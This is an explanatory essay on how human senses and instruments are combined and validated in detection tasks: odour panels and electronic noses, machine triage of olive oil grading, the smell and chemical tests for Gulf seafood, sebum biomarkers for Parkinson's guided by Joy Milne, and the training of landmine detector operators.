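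Many volunteers fail. Turek began with 54 people in Kraków and asked them to rank five n-butanol samples by strength. Only 23 did so well enough to continue, and 12 of those met the standard's requirements after 20 hours of training. Panellists may not smoke, eat or chew gum from half an hour before a session, must go easy on perfume that day, and stay away if they have a cold. They may not discuss their answers during the session, which keeps their errors more independent. The revised standard also requires the threshold data that qualify a panellist to be no more than 12 months old, according to van Harreveld (2021), in *What is new in the revised EN13725:2021 standard?*

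A technician collects the odorous gas in a bag, and the panel must assess it within 30 hours because samples degrade. The session starts with a dilution too weak to smell and moves to stronger ones, which limits the adaptation that a strong smell would cause. *Who Likes Sweets?*, a nutrition study, tested its participants' sense of smell with a version of this method in which a machine halved the dilution factor at each step. The machine gave each person 2.2 seconds of odour, alternating with plain air, and they pressed a button when they smelled something. The plain air makes it possible to identify people who press the button when there is no odour.

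Suppose four panellists assess air from a composting hall. A common rule sets each person's threshold at the geometric mean of two dilutions, the last at which they missed the odour and the first at which they detected it. *Recovery of Agricultural Odors and Odorous Compounds from Polyvinyl Fluoride Film Bags* describes this rule for tests under a US standard.

| Panellist | Last dilution missed | First dilution detected | Individual threshold |
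|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,448 |
| B | 1,024 | 512 | 724 |
| C | 1,024 | 512 | 724 |
| D | 512 | 256 | 362 |

At a dilution of 1,024, one person in four notices the smell, and at 512 three do, so the 50% point lies between them. The geometric mean of the four thresholds puts it at

$$(1448 \times 724 \times 724 \times 362)^{1/4} \approx 724$$

and the sample has 724 odour units per cubic metre. If a second person like A replaced D, the same air would measure 1,024, or 41% more. The standard's minimum is four panellists, and Turek recommends at least six.

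### Why the panel remains the reference

A panel is slow and expensive, and it measures only the moment at which somebody filled the bag. It also gives no information about what the smell is. Bax, Sironi and Capelli (2020), in *How Can Odors Be Measured?*, list both limits, and then explain why chemical analysis has not replaced the method. The obvious chemical substitute divides the concentration $C_i$ of each compound by its odour threshold $T_i$ and adds up the results:

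$$\text{odour activity value} = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{T_i}$$

Two compounds, each at half its threshold, would give a sum of 1, so the mixture should be just noticeable. But compounds can strengthen or mask one another, and the sum doesn't account for either effect. Published thresholds for the same compound also often differ by several orders of magnitude. The method works tolerably for a few chemicals but badly for the complex mixtures that waste plants emit.

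A panel avoids these problems because it responds to the whole mixture. Odour concentration measures how detectable the air is to people, so people are the reference by definition. If an instrument and a well-run panel disagree about it, the instrument is wrong, even if its chemical measurements are perfect.

Panellists' sensitivity can also drift, so panels are not always right. In *Key Odorants from Pig Production Based on Improved Measurements*, two of eight qualified panellists became less sensitive to n-butanol during the study and fell outside the permitted range. Someone who meets the n-butanol criterion may still be unusually sensitive or insensitive to other smells. According to *The bombshell that Mr Antonsson and his collaborators have just dropped*, an article on the odour-industry site Olores, Antonsson and colleagues analysed results from 78 laboratories and found that sensitivity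 to n-butanol did not carry over to tetrahydrothiophene, a sulphur compound. Some German laboratories swap panellists according to the type of odour, which makes results more consistent within a laboratory but increases the differences between laboratories. Adding panellists or repeating the test does little to reduce those differences.

Odour concentration is also only part of what a neighbour complains about, since a bakery and a rendering plant can have the same number of odour units. CEN excludes annoyance and unpleasantness from the standard and calls the relation between measured odour and nuisance highly complex.

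### From gas sensors to a named smell

The individual sensors in an electronic nose are rather poor at telling gases apart. Many contain a metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface (*How do you make an electronic nose smart?*, Advanced Science News, 2022). A single sensor cannot distinguish a small amount of a gas that affects it strongly from a large amount of one that affects it weakly.

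An electronic nose can distinguish odour sources by using several sensors with different, overlapping sensitivities. Suppose biogas lowers the resistance of sensor 1 by 40% and of sensor 2 by 10%, while air from a waste hall lowers them by 15% and 30%. The pattern across the sensors then indicates the source, and the size of the response indicates the strength. The University of Warwick's *Electronic Noses* calls this pattern a chemical fingerprint. It notes that these devices typically have 32 sensors or fewer, while people have about 350 types of smell receptor, and that the devices are still less sensitive and selective than the human nose.

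The device must be trained before it can interpret the fingerprints. Technicians collect air from each source at the plant, a panel measures its odour concentration, and the device then analyses diluted portions of the same air. Software learns which fingerprints match each source, and then which match each concentration. In operation, the device first chooses a source and then estimates the concentration with a formula fitted to that source, so if it chooses the wrong source, it also uses the wrong formula.

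Training takes a lot of human work. *Assessment of Odour Emission During the Composting Process by Using Olfactory Methods* notes that the sensors run on their own, but a person must be present for long periods to collect the reference data for building the model and later testing it. In return, the plant gets readings day and night that are not affected by fatigue or by an assessor getting used to the smell.

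### Sixteen months at a waste plant

Ratti and Capelli (2026), in *Data processing approaches for sensors humidity and drift compensation*, tested an electronic nose at an Italian university's study site, at the fence of a plant that turns organic household waste into biomethane and compost. The device had four metal oxide sensors, two for ammonia and hydrogen sulphide, and one for volatile organic compounds in general. They trained it on 153 samples from March to September 2024 and tested it on 83 more in March and July 2025. An odour panel measured the undiluted air from each source, and the researchers diluted it on site to the low concentrations they expected at the fence.

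Between training and testing, one sensor's resistance in clean air changed drastically. This resistance is the baseline that the software compares other readings with. The change was an abrupt case of *drift*, a lasting change in a sensor's response. Humidity also shifts the baseline, but from hour to hour, so damp air can look like an odour or hide one.

Without any correction, the software identified the source of 44% of the test samples. It recognised clean air every time and biogas 89% of the time, but the plant's other odours only 4% of the time. Those other odours made up 49 of the 83 test samples, so a program that assigned every sample to that category would have scored 59%.

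Ratti and Capelli tried two corrections, both of which estimate each sensor's resistance in clean air at the current humidity and measure the response relative to that. One then uses months of baseline data to remove variation unrelated to odour. The other keeps re-estimating the baseline from the most recent data. Either correction raised accuracy to between 88% and 93%, depending on the details, and the device still never classified clean air as an odour. But the test included only 11 clean-air samples. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 10%, the device would classify all 11 correctly about three times in ten, and people would soon start to ignore a fence monitor that raised a false alarm on one reading in ten.

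The corrected device also estimated odour concentration with little systematic error. Its reported precision was 3.43 to 3.95, slightly worse than the limit of 3 that EN 13725 sets for panels. Ratti and Capelli obtained these values by converting a standard deviation from logarithms back to a ratio and then multiplying it by 1.96. The multiplication should come before the conversion, which gives about 3.0 for the best version, right on the limit. If the panel measured 300 odour units, that version would usually give between 100 and 900. That range is wide, but the panel's own measurements have an uncertainty of about 50%, so even a perfect instrument would not have matched them closely.

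These figures come from bags of air that the researchers prepared, so they do not show how often the device would detect a real plume blowing over the fence. The 83 samples are also less evidence than they seem, because many were dilutions of the same original air.

Other recent results appear better. *Blind Prediction of Odor Concentration in Deodorization Process in Wastewater Treatment Plant* (Crosnier, Nevers and colleagues, 2025) reports 90% accuracy on blind samples with the same model of device, after three months of training at a large sewage works near Paris. Some of the researchers work for the device's manufacturer, and their one-page abstract does not give the number of samples. *A Novel Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Method for Electronic Nose Design* (Teker, Yonar and Yiğit, 2026) reports an average error of 11% against olfactometry, but only for n-butanol. A single pure substance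 is the easiest case for an instrument because there are no other compounds to mask or strengthen its odour.

### Smells outside the training data

Ratti and Capelli originally wanted the device to separate four classes: clean air, biogas, air from the waste halls, and air that had passed through the biofilters, which are supposed to remove the smell. But the biofilters were not working properly, and the air leaving them smelled much like the air from the halls, so the researchers merged those two classes. The accuracy figures above are for the resulting three classes. Merging them was reasonable, although a failing biofilter is one of the things a plant manager would most want an odour monitor to detect.

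A classifier of this kind assigns every sample to one of the classes it was trained on, unless somebody has added a way to reject unfamiliar patterns. Without that addition, if a neighbouring farmer burns straw, it will label the smoke as air, biogas or plant odour. A person at the fence might not be able to name the smoke either, but would probably notice that it was unusual for the place.

The correction based on recent data may have a weakness similar to human adaptation. If a faint odour lasted for days and the software classified it as clean air, the new baseline would include it. Ratti and Capelli did not test for this, and the risk depends on how the software identifies which recent readings were odourless.

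The decision to raise an alarm should depend on the weather as well as the reading at the fence, because the wind can carry a moderate odour to nearby houses on one night and disperse a stronger one on another. Lotesoriere, Bax and Capelli (2024), in *Electronic nose for odor monitoring at a landfill fenceline*, compared odour events at the fence with those at a location off the site, and concluded that the alarm threshold should vary with the weather.

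Italy has a national standard for testing electronic noses in the field, UNI 11761:2023, which Ratti and Capelli followed. A European standard, EN 18443, is still in draft. It is CEN's second attempt; the first failed. *Working Group 41 of CEN Dealing with IOMSs Met in Paris* (2025) reports that the group had about 150 comments to work through at a single meeting. DIN's *Instrumental Odour Monitoring Systems (IOMS)* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft, warns that humidity, temperature and odourless compounds can all produce false results. The draft has separate parts for definitions, technical requirements and field validation. It does not cover measuring odour concentration in odour units, for which EN 13725 remains the reference, and it does not aim to show that the two methods are equivalent. A panel would therefore still be needed to check an electronic nose that met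 the new standard.

### Olive oil: sending the doubtful samples to people

Since 1991, European law has required a tasting panel as well as chemical tests to grade virgin olive oil as extra virgin, virgin or lampante. Lampante oil must be refined before it can be sold as food. Eight to twelve trained tasters smell and taste the oil from a dark glass, so that its colour does not influence them. They mark the strength of its fruitiness and of defects such as rancidity on a ten-centimetre line.

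The panel leader takes the median of the tasters' marks. An extra virgin oil must have some fruitiness and a median of zero for its strongest defect. If only three of eight tasters detect the defect, the median is still zero and the grade doesn't change. Virgin oil may have a median defect of up to 3.5, and anything above that is lampante.

Tasters tire, and a strong oil affects how the next one tastes. The International Olive Council, whose method the law follows, recommends at most four samples in a session and three sessions a day. Twelve oils a day is very few for a market where every batch needs a grade, so researchers asked which oils a machine could grade on its own.

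Quintanilla-Casas, Marin and colleagues (2020) tested such a scheme in *Supporting the Sensory Panel to Grade Virgin Olive Oils*, as part of OLEUM, an EU-funded project on olive oil quality and fraud. Six panels had graded more than 300 oils from two harvests. A gas chromatograph separated the vapour above each oil into its compounds, and a mass spectrometer measured them. The software used the whole trace as a fingerprint, much as an electronic nose uses its sensor pattern.

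Two classifiers, applied one after the other, sorted the oils into the three grades. Each gave a score, and the researchers set a range around the cut-off where they considered the result too uncertain to use. Oils that scored within that range went to the panel, and the rest got the machine's grade. This is *triage*, a rule that sends some items to the machine alone and others to a person.

The machine passed 23.3% of the oils to the panel and graded the rest itself, getting 78.9% of those right. The study reports 84.0% accuracy for the whole scheme. For 1,000 oils, the arithmetic is roughly as follows.

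| Route | Oils | Correct grade | Wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 767 | 605 | 162 |
| Panel | 233 | 233 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 838 | 162 |

The panel's workload falls by more than three quarters, but the machine misgrades about one in five of the oils it classes as clear cases, and these account for all the errors. A producer whose extra virgin oil was graded as virgin would lose money and would certainly demand a panel test, whereas a shopper who bought virgin oil sold as extra virgin would probably never find out.

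The zero in the panel's row is an assumption, because the panel's grade is defined as the correct one. That assumption is least secure for these oils, which are close to the boundary between grades, where another panel is most likely to disagree. Some of the machine's 162 errors may be cases in which the original panel was wrong.

Widening the uncertain range would reduce the errors but send more oils to the panel. The right width depends on how serious a wrong grade is compared with the expense of a tasting, and it could differ between grades. For example, a regulator might accept an extra virgin result from the machine only at very high scores, but let it flag suspected lampante more freely, since the panel would taste those oils anyway.

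A faster instrument gave similar results. In *Flash Gas Chromatography in Tandem with Chemometrics* (2020), another OLEUM study, Barbieri, Cevoli and colleagues analysed 331 oils and correctly classified 72% to 85% of them in validation on separate samples. Neither study's results were accurate enough for a machine to take over the grading, but a machine could help an inspector decide which bottles to test first when there are a hundred and the panel can taste only twelve a day.

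### Gulf seafood: two tests, and a sample must pass both

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. The US government closed up to 37% of the Gulf's federal waters to fishing. Before reopening an area, the authorities used both human smell and chemical tests to check whether its fish, shrimp, crabs and oysters were fit to sell.

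Once an area had no visible oil, crews caught seafood there and sent it to a panel of at least ten expert assessors. The assessors smelled each sample raw, then smelled and tasted it cooked. At least 70% of them had to detect no oil or dispersant, the chemical that response crews had sprayed to break up the slick. Samples that passed went to a laboratory, which measured polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of compounds in crude oil that includes several carcinogens. Later in 2010 the authorities added a chemical test for a component of the dispersant. An area could reopen only if its seafood passed all the tests.

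As on an inspection line where either detector can raise the alarm, either test could fail a sample. That rule makes sense here because the tests detected different problems. Fish can taste of oil at concentrations that would harm nobody, and no one would buy it. Some of the most harmful hydrocarbons hardly evaporate, so a fish could smell clean and still be unsafe. The olive oil instrument predicts the panel's verdict and can replace the panel when the prediction is secure, but neither the sniffing panel nor the chemical test could have replaced the other. Doing the sensory test first also saved laboratory work, since a sample that smelled of oil had already failed.

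Ylitalo, Krahn and colleagues (2012) reported in *Federal seafood safety response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* that the programme tested more than 8,000 specimens from federal waters. Any hydrocarbons or dispersant the laboratory found were at least a hundred times below the level of concern for human health. The last closed area of federal waters, around the well, reopened on 19 April 2011, almost a year after the explosion.

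These results are good evidence about the seafood but weak evidence about how well the tests detect contamination, because the samples contained so little that neither the assessors nor the laboratory had many chances to miss any. The programme therefore could not establish a hit rate for either under field conditions. The results also depend on where the government set the level of concern. Rotkin-Ellman, Wong and Solomon (2012), in *Seafood Contamination after the BP Gulf Oil Spill and Risks to Vulnerable Populations*, argued that the US Food and Drug Administration had set this level far too high to protect pregnant women and children, partly because the agency assumed that people weigh more and eat less seafood than many Gulf residents do. If they are right, some seafood that passed both tests should have failed the chemical one, and the assessors could not have corrected this by smelling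 more carefully.

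## Parkinson's disease: one woman's sense of smell and a mass spectrometer

Joy Milne, a retired nurse from Perth, Scotland, has hereditary hyperosmia, a heightened sense of smell. An odour panel would probably reject her, because panels exclude people who are unusually sensitive to smells. Her husband Les began giving off a new, musky smell years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease, a progressive brain disease that slows movement and causes stiffness and tremor. She later noticed the same smell on other people with the disease.

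In 2012 Milne asked about the smell at a talk by Tilo Kunath, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh. According to Scientific American's *One Woman's Ability to Sniff Out Parkinson's Offers Hope to Sufferers*, Kunath said he had never heard of such a thing and took the next question. Months later a colleague told him that Milne was right and that he should find her. He then phoned Perdita Barran, a professor of mass spectrometry at the University of Manchester. According to Darik News' *Тялото издава болестта още преди първите симптоми*, Barran at first suspected Milne was simply smelling old people, noticing their symptoms and connecting the two.

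### Twelve shirts

In the first experiment, Milne smelled worn T-shirts without seeing the people who had worn them. Six people with Parkinson's and six without it each wore a shirt for a day, and the researchers bagged and coded the shirts, Kunath explains in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meet the woman who can smell Parkinson's disease*. The two groups were about the same age. American Scientist's *On the Scent Trail of Parkinson's Disease* adds that the researchers cut the shirts in half and that Milne's answers were consistent, which presumably means she gave the same answer for both halves of each shirt.

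Milne picked out all six patients' shirts. She also said that one shirt from the control group smelled of Parkinson's, so she scored 11 out of 12. According to the University of Edinburgh, that shirt's owner contacted Kunath eight months later to say he had been diagnosed with Parkinson's.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. Someone who chose seven of the twelve shirts at random would include all six patients' shirts about once in 132 attempts, and would choose exactly the seven people who turned out to have the disease once in 792. Even so, American Scientist reports that the team could not convince funders until the seventh man was diagnosed. His diagnosis was good evidence because nobody running the experiment could have given the answer away. It also made it less likely that Milne was smelling the patients' medication, since he was presumably not taking any yet.

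But twelve shirts are too few to estimate how often she would be right. Someone who recognizes only 61% of patients on average would still identify all six about one time in 20, and someone who wrongly flags 45% of controls on average would clear the five remaining controls equally often. Published accounts also differ on the number of shirts. The Pathologist reports eight patients and six controls, with an accuracy of 92%. One mistake in 14 shirts would give 93%, while one in 12 gives 92%, so the usual count of 12 is probably right.

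The researchers had expected the smell to come from sweat, but Milne found it on the collars of the shirts. Tests with shirts and medical gauze then traced it to the upper back and forehead, with none in the armpits. The back and forehead produce a lot of sebum, the oily substance that coats the skin, and the Manchester team has sampled it ever since.

### Smelling one compound at a time

Sebum gives off many compounds. In *Discovery of Volatile Biomarkers of Parkinson’s Disease from Sebum* (2019), Trivedi, Sinclair and colleagues looked for those that differ in Parkinson's. They combined gas chromatography, which separates a mixture of vapours, with mass spectrometry, which helps to identify each part. Staff at clinics across the UK wiped gauze over people's upper backs and sent it to Manchester.

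The instrument warmed each piece of gauze to 60 °C in a closed vial and swept the vapour into a tube of absorbent material. Heating the material released the compounds into the column, a tube 30 metres long and a quarter of a millimetre wide with a coating on the inside, and a stream of gas pushed them through it. Compounds that evaporate easily and cling weakly to the coating came out early, while the others emerged as an oven heated the column from 40 to 260 °C over about half an hour. The time a compound takes to come out helps identify it. The mass spectrometer provides further evidence by breaking the molecules into charged fragments and measuring the fragments' masses. Software then searches a library for a known compound that breaks up in the same way.

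For samples from three patients who had not taken any Parkinson's drugs, the researchers split the stream as it left the column, sending part to the mass spectrometer and part to a nose cone, where Milne reported what she smelled and how strong it was. They overlaid her reports on the chromatogram, the instrument's record of what came out when. Between 19 and 21 minutes, she described a "very strong" musky smell like that of Parkinson's. Clean gauze produced no such smell.

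The search for compounds was separate and used measurements from two other groups of people, the first with 20 patients and 10 controls and the second with 20 patients and 11 controls.

| Step | Compounds left |
|---|---|
| Signals that the software separated in the first group | 207 |
| Most useful for telling patients from controls | 17 |
| Found again in the second group at a matching time | 9 |
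| Changed in the same direction in both groups | 4 |
| Statistically significant in both groups | 2 |

Of the last four, eicosane, hippuric acid and octadecanal were higher in patients and perillic aldehyde was lower. Only eicosane and perillic aldehyde passed the significance test in both groups. All four identifications are provisional because they rest on library matches. Perillic aldehyde and octadecanal are also usually plant compounds or food additives, so they may have come from something the person ate or touched. *Detection of Volatile Organic Compounds as an emerging strategy for Parkinson’s disease*, a 2025 review, warns that the skin's constant exposure to its surroundings makes it very hard to tell which compounds come from the body.

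The three compounds that were higher in patients left the column between 20.5 and 20.9 minutes, inside Milne's two-minute window. They were the only three of the nine in that window, and a random choice of four from the nine would include all three about one time in 21. Milne's sense of smell therefore gave some independent support for the compounds the statistics had picked out. The support would be stronger if she had also sniffed separated samples from healthy people, because a comparison with only clean gauze can't show that healthy skin lacks the musky smell.

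The researchers then bought the candidate chemicals, put mixtures of them on gauze and asked Milne to rank the samples by how closely they resembled the Parkinson's smell, without telling her what was in each. The mixtures seemed more familiar to her on gauze that already held a healthy person's sebum. She consistently found the nine-compound mixture closest, with some overlap with the four-compound one, and she described the 17-compound mixture as the same smell but much weaker. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that these chemicals contribute to the smell but may not account for all of it. It is also not quite clear which chemicals she was smelling, because the supplement to their accepted manuscript lists 15 purchased chemicals instead of the expected 17, and octadecanal is not among them.

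### From compounds to a skin swab

The 2019 study also trained a classifier on the first group. The researchers tested it by cross-validation, training it on some of the people, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different splits. It recognised 90% of the patients' samples. They then shuffled the "patient" and "control" labels to make them meaningless and rebuilt the model 26 times. The shuffled versions got between 40% and 90% right. With 207 signals and 30 people, software can often find a combination that seems to separate any two groups. Age also complicates the results, because in the second group the controls averaged 56 years and the unmedicated patients 75. The researchers adjusted for this, but such a large gap is hard to correct for completely.

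Some of the compounds may not have been on the skin in the form the instrument measured. In *Classification of Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder*, Walton-Doyle, Heim and colleagues (2025) suspect that the alkanes they found (simple hydrocarbons such as eicosane) are fragments of larger fats that broke up during the analysis. Such fragments can still be useful markers for a machine, but they would not explain what Milne smells on an unheated shirt.

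By then the Manchester team had also begun to measure the fats directly. *Paper Spray Ionization Ion Mobility Mass Spectrometry of Sebum Classifies Biomarker Classes* (Sarkar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on swabs from 150 people, at three minutes per swab. The operator transfers sebum to a triangle of filter paper, adds a drop of solvent and applies a voltage, which carries the compounds into the mass spectrometer. The University of Manchester's *Parkinson's breakthrough can diagnose disease from skin swabs in 3 minutes* gives Sarkar's count of more than 4,000 compounds, 500 of which differed between patients and controls.

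News reports often give the swab test an accuracy of 95%, a figure that Neuroscience News' *A Nose to Diagnose* took from a university text. Suppose this means a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. About 145,000 people in the UK have Parkinson's, roughly 0.2% of the population. If everyone there took the test, only about 4% of positive results would be correct. The University of Manchester's *Transforming the Parkinson's prognosis* describes the researchers' more sensible plan, in which family doctors could request the swab for people with suspected Parkinson's so that those with high levels of the markers see a neurologist sooner. If 30% of the people tested had the disease, 89% of positive results would be correct.

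That calculation assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 5% in people with symptoms. In the 2025 study, the controls were clinic staff, patients' carers and patients with no neurodegenerative disease. A family doctor would test people whose tremors and stiffness have other causes, and those causes may also change the skin.

The 2025 results were also well short of 95%. Walton-Doyle and colleagues compared 46 patients with 28 controls, recruited in Salford and Innsbruck, and the error rates for the two groups averaged 20%. If both groups had the same error rate, the software would miss about nine patients and wrongly flag about six controls. The true error rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers appear to have tuned the model on the same people they used to measure its errors. They call the work a discovery study and plan to validate it with a larger sample. A convincing validation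 would fix the compounds, the formula and the threshold in advance, then apply them to new patients at clinics that had no part in building the test.

Researchers have not settled on a list of markers either. In 2025, they found 85 signals that helped separate patients from controls, and provisionally identified 28 of them. Perillic aldehyde, hippuric acid and octadecanal are not among the 28, though any of them could be among the other 57.

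### Milne's second blinded test

For the 2025 work, the researchers removed the nose cone from the instrument, which made the signal about ten times stronger. They still asked Milne to sniff swabs. Nine came from people with isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams and have a high risk of developing Parkinson's. Three came from Parkinson's patients and three from controls. Milne first practised on labelled samples, and nobody told her how many of each kind were in the blinded set.

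She correctly told the three patients from the three controls. Of the nine people with the sleep disorder, she said that three smelled of Parkinson's and the other six had a distinct smell of their own. Two of the nine later developed early signs of the disease, and both were among those three. Someone choosing three of the nine at random would include both about one time in 12, so the result is promising but could easily be luck. A news release about the research, About Manchester's *New Manchester study finds skin swabs could detect Parkinson's disease*, claims detection up to seven years before symptoms, but those two people are the study's only direct evidence of detection before symptoms.

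The same release reports that trained dogs also detected Parkinson's from the Manchester team's swabs, so the evidence for a smell no longer depends on Milne alone. Researchers in Germany have looked for a chemical signature with different equipment, using a laser to analyse swabs from the nose, navel and ear. Mediafax's *Mirosul din buric, test pentru Parkinson* reports that they tested 24 people, six of them with Parkinson's, and found a pattern that reappeared in three additional patients. Their results varied with age, so in such a small sample the pattern may partly reflect ageing.

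Habertürk's *Parkinson’un kokusunu aldı, bilim dünyasını harekete geçirdi! Joy Milne’nin sıra dışı yeteneği* reported in 2026 that no hospital uses a smell-based test for Parkinson's in routine care. According to the University of Manchester's undated account, Barran is working with the National Health Service on a test they hope to make available "in the next two years".

### Guiding a detector and checking its alarms

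Milne helped the researchers build a detector by telling them that there was something to find, leading them to sebum and marking a stretch of the chromatogram. One exceptional person can do this work well because later experiments can expose a bad lead. If she had sent the team to the wrong patch of skin, the patients' samples would probably have looked like everyone else's, and the researchers would have lost time and money. Her mistakes could not easily enter the software either, since it was trained on neurologists' diagnoses, whereas an electronic nose is trained on a panel's measurements.

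Checking a finished detector's alarms is a different job, because the checker has to judge one patient after another, and a mistake can send a healthy person for needless tests or reassure someone who is ill. A clinic would need several capable checkers and would need to know each one's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Measuring these rates takes many more samples than showing that a smell exists. To be 95% confident that a checker's false-alarm rate is below 5%, researchers would have to present samples from at least 59 healthy people and see no false alarms. Milne correctly cleared eight healthy people in her two blinded tests.

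## Landmine detection: expert operators and handheld detectors

In the 1990s, the US Army was short of skilled mine detector operators, much as a clinic would be short of people like Joy Milne. Its soldiers missed most plastic mines in tests, while a few experienced deminers found more than 90% of them with the same handheld detector. James Staszewski, a cognitive psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied two of these experts, identified their techniques, and taught them to ordinary soldiers in 12 to 15 hours. The Army then introduced a better detector, which took even more skill to use well.

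### What the sensors respond to

A metal detector sends an electromagnetic signal into the ground, which makes conductive objects produce a weak magnetic field. If that field exceeds a set threshold, the operator hears a sound. Mines with metal cases are easy to detect, but many newer ones have plastic bodies and only a tiny metal part in the firing mechanism. *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill* (Staszewski, 2002) cites a 1991 Army test of the AN/PSS-12, which then became the standard detector. Soldiers found nearly all the mines that contained plenty of metal, but only 3% of the copies of the M14, a small plastic anti-personnel mine.

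A lower threshold would pick up smaller pieces of metal, but minefields are full of those. *Handheld Standoff Mine Detection System (HSTAMIDS) Field Evaluation in Thailand*, by Doheny, Burke and colleagues, reports that deminers working near the Cambodian border removed seven anti-personnel mines and about 4,500 metal fragments in one month of 2003. A detector that signalled every piece would have had a positive predictive value of 0.16%, or roughly one mine for every 640 signals. Investigating each signal took 20 to 30 minutes, so the deminers spent at least 1,500 hours on scrap.

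Ground-penetrating radar sends radio waves into the soil and picks up reflections from anything whose electrical properties differ from the soil's, including plastic. It also reacts to some features of the terrain. The AN/PSS-14, which the Army began to deploy in 2003, combines radar with a metal detector and gives each its own sound. Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues (2006) explain in *Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training* that the device produces a radar beep only if it also registers some metal, though the metal signal can be too weak to trigger the metal tone. A mine with no metal would therefore produce no sound.

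The operator has to infer what the object is from where each sound starts, stops and changes as the detector moves, because neither sound identifies it. The *halo* is the area over which the operator can hear the metal tone. *Decay in AN/PSS-14 Operator Skill at 30, 60, & 90 Days* (Hancock, 2006) describes how the two signals typically compare.

| Buried object | Metal tone | Radar beep |
|---|---|---|
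| Metal mine | Large halo, extending well beyond the mine | Over the mine, ending near its edge |
| Low-metal mine | Small spot near the centre | Over the mine's body, often wider than the halo |
| Nail or small fragment | A halo, often irregular | Usually none |

Scrap beside a mine distorts this pattern. If the two halos overlap, the tone never stops between the objects, and the operator has to find the boundary by listening for a change in pitch or loudness.

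### Recording two experts

Staszewski (1999), in *Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill*, made a first model of how two experienced operators of the AN/PSS-12 worked. They were Floyd "Rocky" Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who cleared mines with a humanitarian group, and his protégé. According to Minkel's *Swept Up in Land Mines*, Staszewski filmed the two men searching for dummy mines at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia. He recorded the position of the detector head, the clicks it made, and what the men said as they thought aloud. People can be wrong about how they reach a judgement, but the recordings let him compare what the men said with what they did. After another round of tests, his team analysed the recordings second by second.

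The Army's instructions recommended moving the detector head at three feet per second, but the experts moved it at about one foot per second, in overlapping sweeps. When they heard a click, they moved the head around the spot to find where the sound began and ended, and built up a mental image of the object's outline. Staszewski called this "prospecting for familiar spatial patterns."

A single click from the detector would not distinguish a low-metal mine from a piece of wire, but the extent of the sound can help. If the sound stops 5 cm from a point in every direction, the small round patch could be a low-metal mine. If it stops after 4 cm in one direction but continues for 20 cm in another, a piece of wire or two objects close together are more likely.

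### Teaching the method to soldiers

If the experts had learned their skill through experience, other people should be able to learn it too. Staszewski tested this in 1999 with 20 Army combat engineers who had just finished their standard training, which included the AN/PSS-12. In a first test, they found 57% of the simulated mines. They found 91% of the metal anti-tank mines and 74% of the metal anti-personnel mines, but only 40% of the low-metal mines as a group and 16% of the M14 copies.

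Some of the soldiers then practised the experts' method for 12 to 15 hours each, with feedback after every exercise, while the rest served as a control group. The trained soldiers' hit rate rose to 94%, and they did about as well in body armour. Eight of them later searched a gravel road for real mines with disabled firing mechanisms. They found 97%, including every M14, and each soldier found at least 90%. The practice targets were hockey pucks with small metal parts inside, and the full set of training aids cost less than $7,000.

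Staszewski reports that the trained group's overall hit rate was three times the control group's, which is puzzling. That would put the control group at about 31%, but the two groups had performed alike in the first test and had found 57% between them. His claim of a more than sixfold advantage on M14 copies is easier to reconcile with the earlier results, since six times the earlier 16% is 96%.

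In September 2001, instructors at Fort Polk, Louisiana, tried a much shorter course. Soldiers searched the test lanes with the old technique, took a 20- to 30-minute class, practiced for a few minutes, and then searched again with the new technique.

| Mine | Old technique | New technique |
|---|---|---|
| M15 (anti-tank, metal) | 75% of 75 | 94% of 62 |
| M16 (anti-personnel, metal) | 72% of 75 | 94% of 62 |
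| VS 2.2 (anti-tank, low-metal) | 29% of 225 | 85% of 186 |
| PMA-3 (anti-personnel, low-metal) | 35% of 300 | 87% of 248 |
| M14 (anti-personnel, least metal) | 17% of 375 | 75% of 310 |

These improvements are large, but there was no control group. If soldiers searched the same lane twice, some may have remembered where the mines were. Judging from the mine counts, there were 75 runs before the class and only 62 after it, so some soldiers probably have no second result. Staszewski's report gives no false-alarm rate for any of these studies, so some of the extra hits may have come from soldiers marking more spots. But random markers would rarely land on something as small as an M14, so this cannot explain most of the rise. The Army adopted the new training in February 2002.

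### Adding radar

Doheny and colleagues tested the AN/PSS-14 in Thailand in late 2004. They buried 110 inert mines of 15 types in ten lanes, each a metre wide and 25 metres long, and left the existing scrap in the soil. Two experienced Thai deminers searched with the metal detector they used at work, and two experienced Americans used the AN/PSS-14. Five deminers from Thailand and Cambodia also used the AN/PSS-14 after a training course. Each group covered every lane four times, so it encountered about 440 mines.

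The deminers using the metal detector marked every signal as a possible mine, as standard procedure requires. The AN/PSS-14 operators also marked every signal, but used different colours for mines and scrap.

| | Metal detector | Experienced AN/PSS-14 operators: any signal | Same operators: called a mine | AN/PSS-14 trainees: any signal | Same trainees: called a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank, metal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
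| Anti-personnel, metal | 98% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Anti-tank, low-metal | 29% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| Anti-personnel, low-metal | 96% | 99% | 93% | 97% | 80% |
| All mines | 76% | 99.7% | 94% | 98% | 86% |
| False alarms per square metre | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The AN/PSS-14 was clearly a better sensor than the metal detector. It gave its experienced operators a signal for all but one of the 440 mines, and the one miss was a marker placed 2 cm too far from the mine to count. The metal detector's main weakness was low-metal anti-tank mines, probably because they were 10 cm down, twice as deep as the anti-personnel mines.

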